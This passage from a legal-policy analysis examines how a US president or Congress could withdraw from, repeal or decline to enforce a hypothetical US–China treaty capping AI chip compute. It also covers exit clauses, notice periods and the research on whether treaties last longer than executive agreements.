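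Michael Gerrard, a climate law professor, thought judges might again call treaty withdrawal a political question and might then treat rejoining the same way, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties*. A later president might therefore be able to rejoin the climate convention without a new Senate vote. The same possibility would help China little, because a five-year compute treaty that a president abandoned in 2029 would have expired before the next presidential term began in 2033.

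### Leaving other agreements

A president can end a sole executive agreement without Congress because it was made without Congress's approval. For an agreement approved by both houses, whether the president can withdraw alone depends more on the statute that authorized it. In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Trump could leave NAFTA without Congress's approval, because presidents may leave such agreements unless the authorizing statute restricts withdrawal. Critics, including John Yoo, had argued that he would need that approval because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. Courts never had to decide, because Trump negotiated a replacement that Congress approved.

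The two opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel imply that, in the executive branch's view, Congress can restrict a president's exit from an agreement that both houses approved but not from a treaty. China might therefore get better protection against US withdrawal from an agreement approved by both houses, even though that form needs fewer Senate votes. A later administration could try to extend the 2020 argument to both forms, though.

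Congress can also force an unwilling president to end an agreement. In 1986 it overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that ordered the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied. If two-thirds of both houses opposed a compute agreement, a president who supported it might have to withdraw the United States from it.

Nonbinding commitments are the easiest to end. On May 8, 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, which had survived a review by Congress less than three years earlier. He needed no vote and did not have to give Iran notice. The sanctions relief depended largely on temporary waivers, which he could end. He gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind up their business, and all the sanctions had returned by early November. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for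 about another year, then began to exceed them.

If the United States eased its controls on chip exports to China only through Commerce Department rules, it could reverse that change just as easily, but doing so would not bring back chips that had already reached China.

| Form of the American promise | Who could end it | What would happen to a cap on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Probably the president alone | A separate cap statute stays in force unless its text says otherwise |
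| Agreement approved by both houses | Probably the president alone, unless the statute restricts him | The cap stays in force unless the statute says otherwise |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | The president can revoke any orders he issued under older laws |
| Nonbinding commitment | The president alone, without notice | The president can revoke any such orders, and companies can drop their pledges |

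### Repealing the cap

A president cannot repeal a statute by leaving the agreement it implements. Repeal requires a new law, so 41 senators who still supported the cap could block repeal with a filibuster, even if the president and a majority of both houses favored it.

If Congress wanted to end the cap, China could not use a treaty to stop it. Under the later-in-time rule, when a federal statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty or an agreement that Congress has approved, US courts apply whichever is more recent.

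In an early example, *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), the Supreme Court accepted that a law violated treaties with China but applied it anyway because it was more recent than the treaties. The treaties, signed in 1868 and 1880, promised, among other things, that Chinese laborers already in the United States could leave and return. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for 12 years, visited China in 1887 with a certificate that entitled him to come back. While he was at sea on his way back, Congress cancelled all such certificates, and officials refused to let him land.

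If Congress raised the American ceiling to 12 million H100-equivalents in 2029 without leaving the agreement, American courts would let the four companies keep all their chips, but the United States would still be breaking its promise to China under international law. The new law would have to be clear that it overrides the cap, since judges try to read statutes in a way that avoids violating treaties. A general instruction to promote AI infrastructure would probably not be enough.

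How Congress linked the cap to the agreement would matter more to China. If the quotas ended automatically whenever the agreement did, a president could free the companies simply by withdrawing. Congress could instead provide that the quotas end early only if China leaves or commits a serious breach. A president who withdrew would then free China from its limits while American companies remained under theirs. That would be a strong reason to stay in the agreement, but some members of Congress would refuse to vote for such a law.

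### Keeping the law but not enforcing it

A president in that position might prefer to keep the agreement and ignore the companies' surplus chips. The Constitution requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," but courts seldom order the government to punish a particular violator. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

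Trump's treatment of the TikTok ban shows how far a president can go in declining to enforce a law. On January 20, 2025, the day after the ban took effect, he told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended the delay several times, and TikTok was still operating under Chinese ownership at the end of the year. The Justice Department also told companies such as Apple and Google, which faced large fines for distributing the app, that it was giving up its claims against them.

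At a fine of $20 per surplus chip per day, the largest company in the example would owe about $11.7 billion after ignoring its quota for two years. The government generally has five years to sue for civil fines, so a later administration could still collect, and the company's lawyers might advise it to comply despite the president's assurances. Congress should forbid officials to waive fines that have already built up, because a waiver like the one for TikTok could remove the risk of later collection.

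Congress could also let companies that stay within their quotas sue rivals that exceed theirs. The compliant companies would be losing customers to a competitor with more chips than the law allowed, so they would have a good chance of showing the concrete injury that federal courts require.

China's inspectors would probably notice the surplus at their next count, but China could not make an American agency collect a fine. It could respond by suspending its own limits. Finke notes that Russia, alleging American violations, announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START without withdrawing from the treaty.

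### Do treaties last longer?

If presidents can leave every form of agreement so easily, China might wonder whether Senate approval is worth the extra votes it requires. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) tested whether treaties last longer than executive agreements.

The study covered agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and that appear in *Treaties in Force*, a list the State Department publishes regularly. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended if it was on the list one year and missing the next. He used survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. After accounting for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the White House and Congress, he found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. Cambridge University Press'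 *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* summarizes the research.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objected that Nyarko had left out how long governments meant each agreement to last. For example, the United States made four successive food agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967 so that the two governments could adjust the goods and quantities as markets changed. Nyarko's measure would count agreements like these as several endings, although cooperation continued throughout. In Koremenos's sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

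This objection applies to the fictional compute agreement, which would leave the list after five years even if both countries had kept every promise.

Treaties may also last for reasons other than their form. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, suggests that presidents may choose the treaty form when they expect broad support, and that senators may demand it for agreements with large benefits or burdens. Such agreements might last longer in any form. Nyarko also warned against firm conclusions about cause. Swaine adds that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended, so an exit by the other country counts the same as an American one. An agreement that both sides ignore can stay on the list for decades.

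Nyarko's result suggests that treaties and executive agreements differ in practice, but it is little evidence of whether Senate approval would make a given president keep a compute cap. Foreign governments do not seem to have put much weight on Senate approval. Swaine found few cases in which another country insisted on Senate consent rather than approval by both houses. For SALT II and a 2002 nuclear treaty with Russia, the pressure to use a treaty came from American senators.

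### Making exit slower or more costly

A notice period gives the other country time to prepare. Finke recommends that an agreement limiting AI training let a country leave on four months' notice if it cites "extraordinary events." That is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements examined in an earlier study. He based the four months on the record time for building a frontier data center, because he was mainly worried about a country outside the agreement catching up.

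In the fictional agreement, China would worry more about a US exit. If the surplus 2 million H100-equivalents were unplugged but still in American data centers, the companies could probably reconnect them within weeks of an exit. China has far fewer chips and depends partly on imports, so it would need much longer to respond and should ask for at least a year's notice.

A long notice period also gives a president, or his successor, time to reconsider. Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, which required a year's notice, and President Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021 before it took effect. But if a president gave a year's notice on taking office in January 2029, the United States would leave the compute agreement halfway through its term.

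Requiring "extraordinary events" before withdrawal adds little protection, because the country that wants to leave usually judges for itself whether they have occurred. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had such a clause, and President George W. Bush satisfied it by citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states.

Negotiators could instead leave out any right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke would prefer no exit clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and did not allow any party to leave before the end of 1936. He also warns that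 a country with no lawful way out may be more likely to cheat.

Leaving out the withdrawal clause would also weaken a president's domestic legal case for withdrawing, because the mainstream view that Biniaz and Galbraith describe covers only withdrawals that international law allows. Courts might still refuse to intervene. A five-year term without an exit is much easier to accept than a 14-year one, but senators would probably insist on some way out if China cheated. The agreement could allow withdrawal only after a serious breach.

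Congress could pass a law barring the president from leaving a compute treaty on his own, as it did for NATO in December 2023. The NATO law says the president may not leave the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, or spend federal money on leaving. A president could cite the Office of Legal Counsel's 2020 opinion and call the compute bar unconstitutional. But he would be defying a statute, so his authority would be at its weakest under Justice Robert Jackson's test from the steel seizure case. Congress would also have taken a formal position, which might satisfy a judge who shared Powell's view in *Goldwater*. The bar would prevent only a formal exit, so Congress would still need the safeguards against a president who stopped enforcing the quotas.

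Staged chip relief works without a court. Suppose the United States promised China 2 million chips in 20 quarterly batches of 100,000, each after a successful inspection. By January 2029, China would have received six batches, or 600,000 chips. If the new president left the agreement, China would lose the other 1.4 million but could stop observing its own limit. China would want larger batches early, before the change of president, while the United States would want them late, because undelivered chips are its main means of keeping China in the agreement. That leverage would shrink with every delivery, and only 100,000 chips would remain by the final quarter.

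The sales would also give American chipmakers a reason to oppose an exit. At MIRI's price, each batch would be worth about $3.1 billion. But chipmakers could expect to earn more from American customers once the cap was gone, so China could not count on their support.

Dismantling the surplus American chips would probably do more to slow an exit. At 250,000 H100-equivalents a month, the companies would need eight months to replace the 2 million they had given up. The United States might have to compensate the chips' owners.
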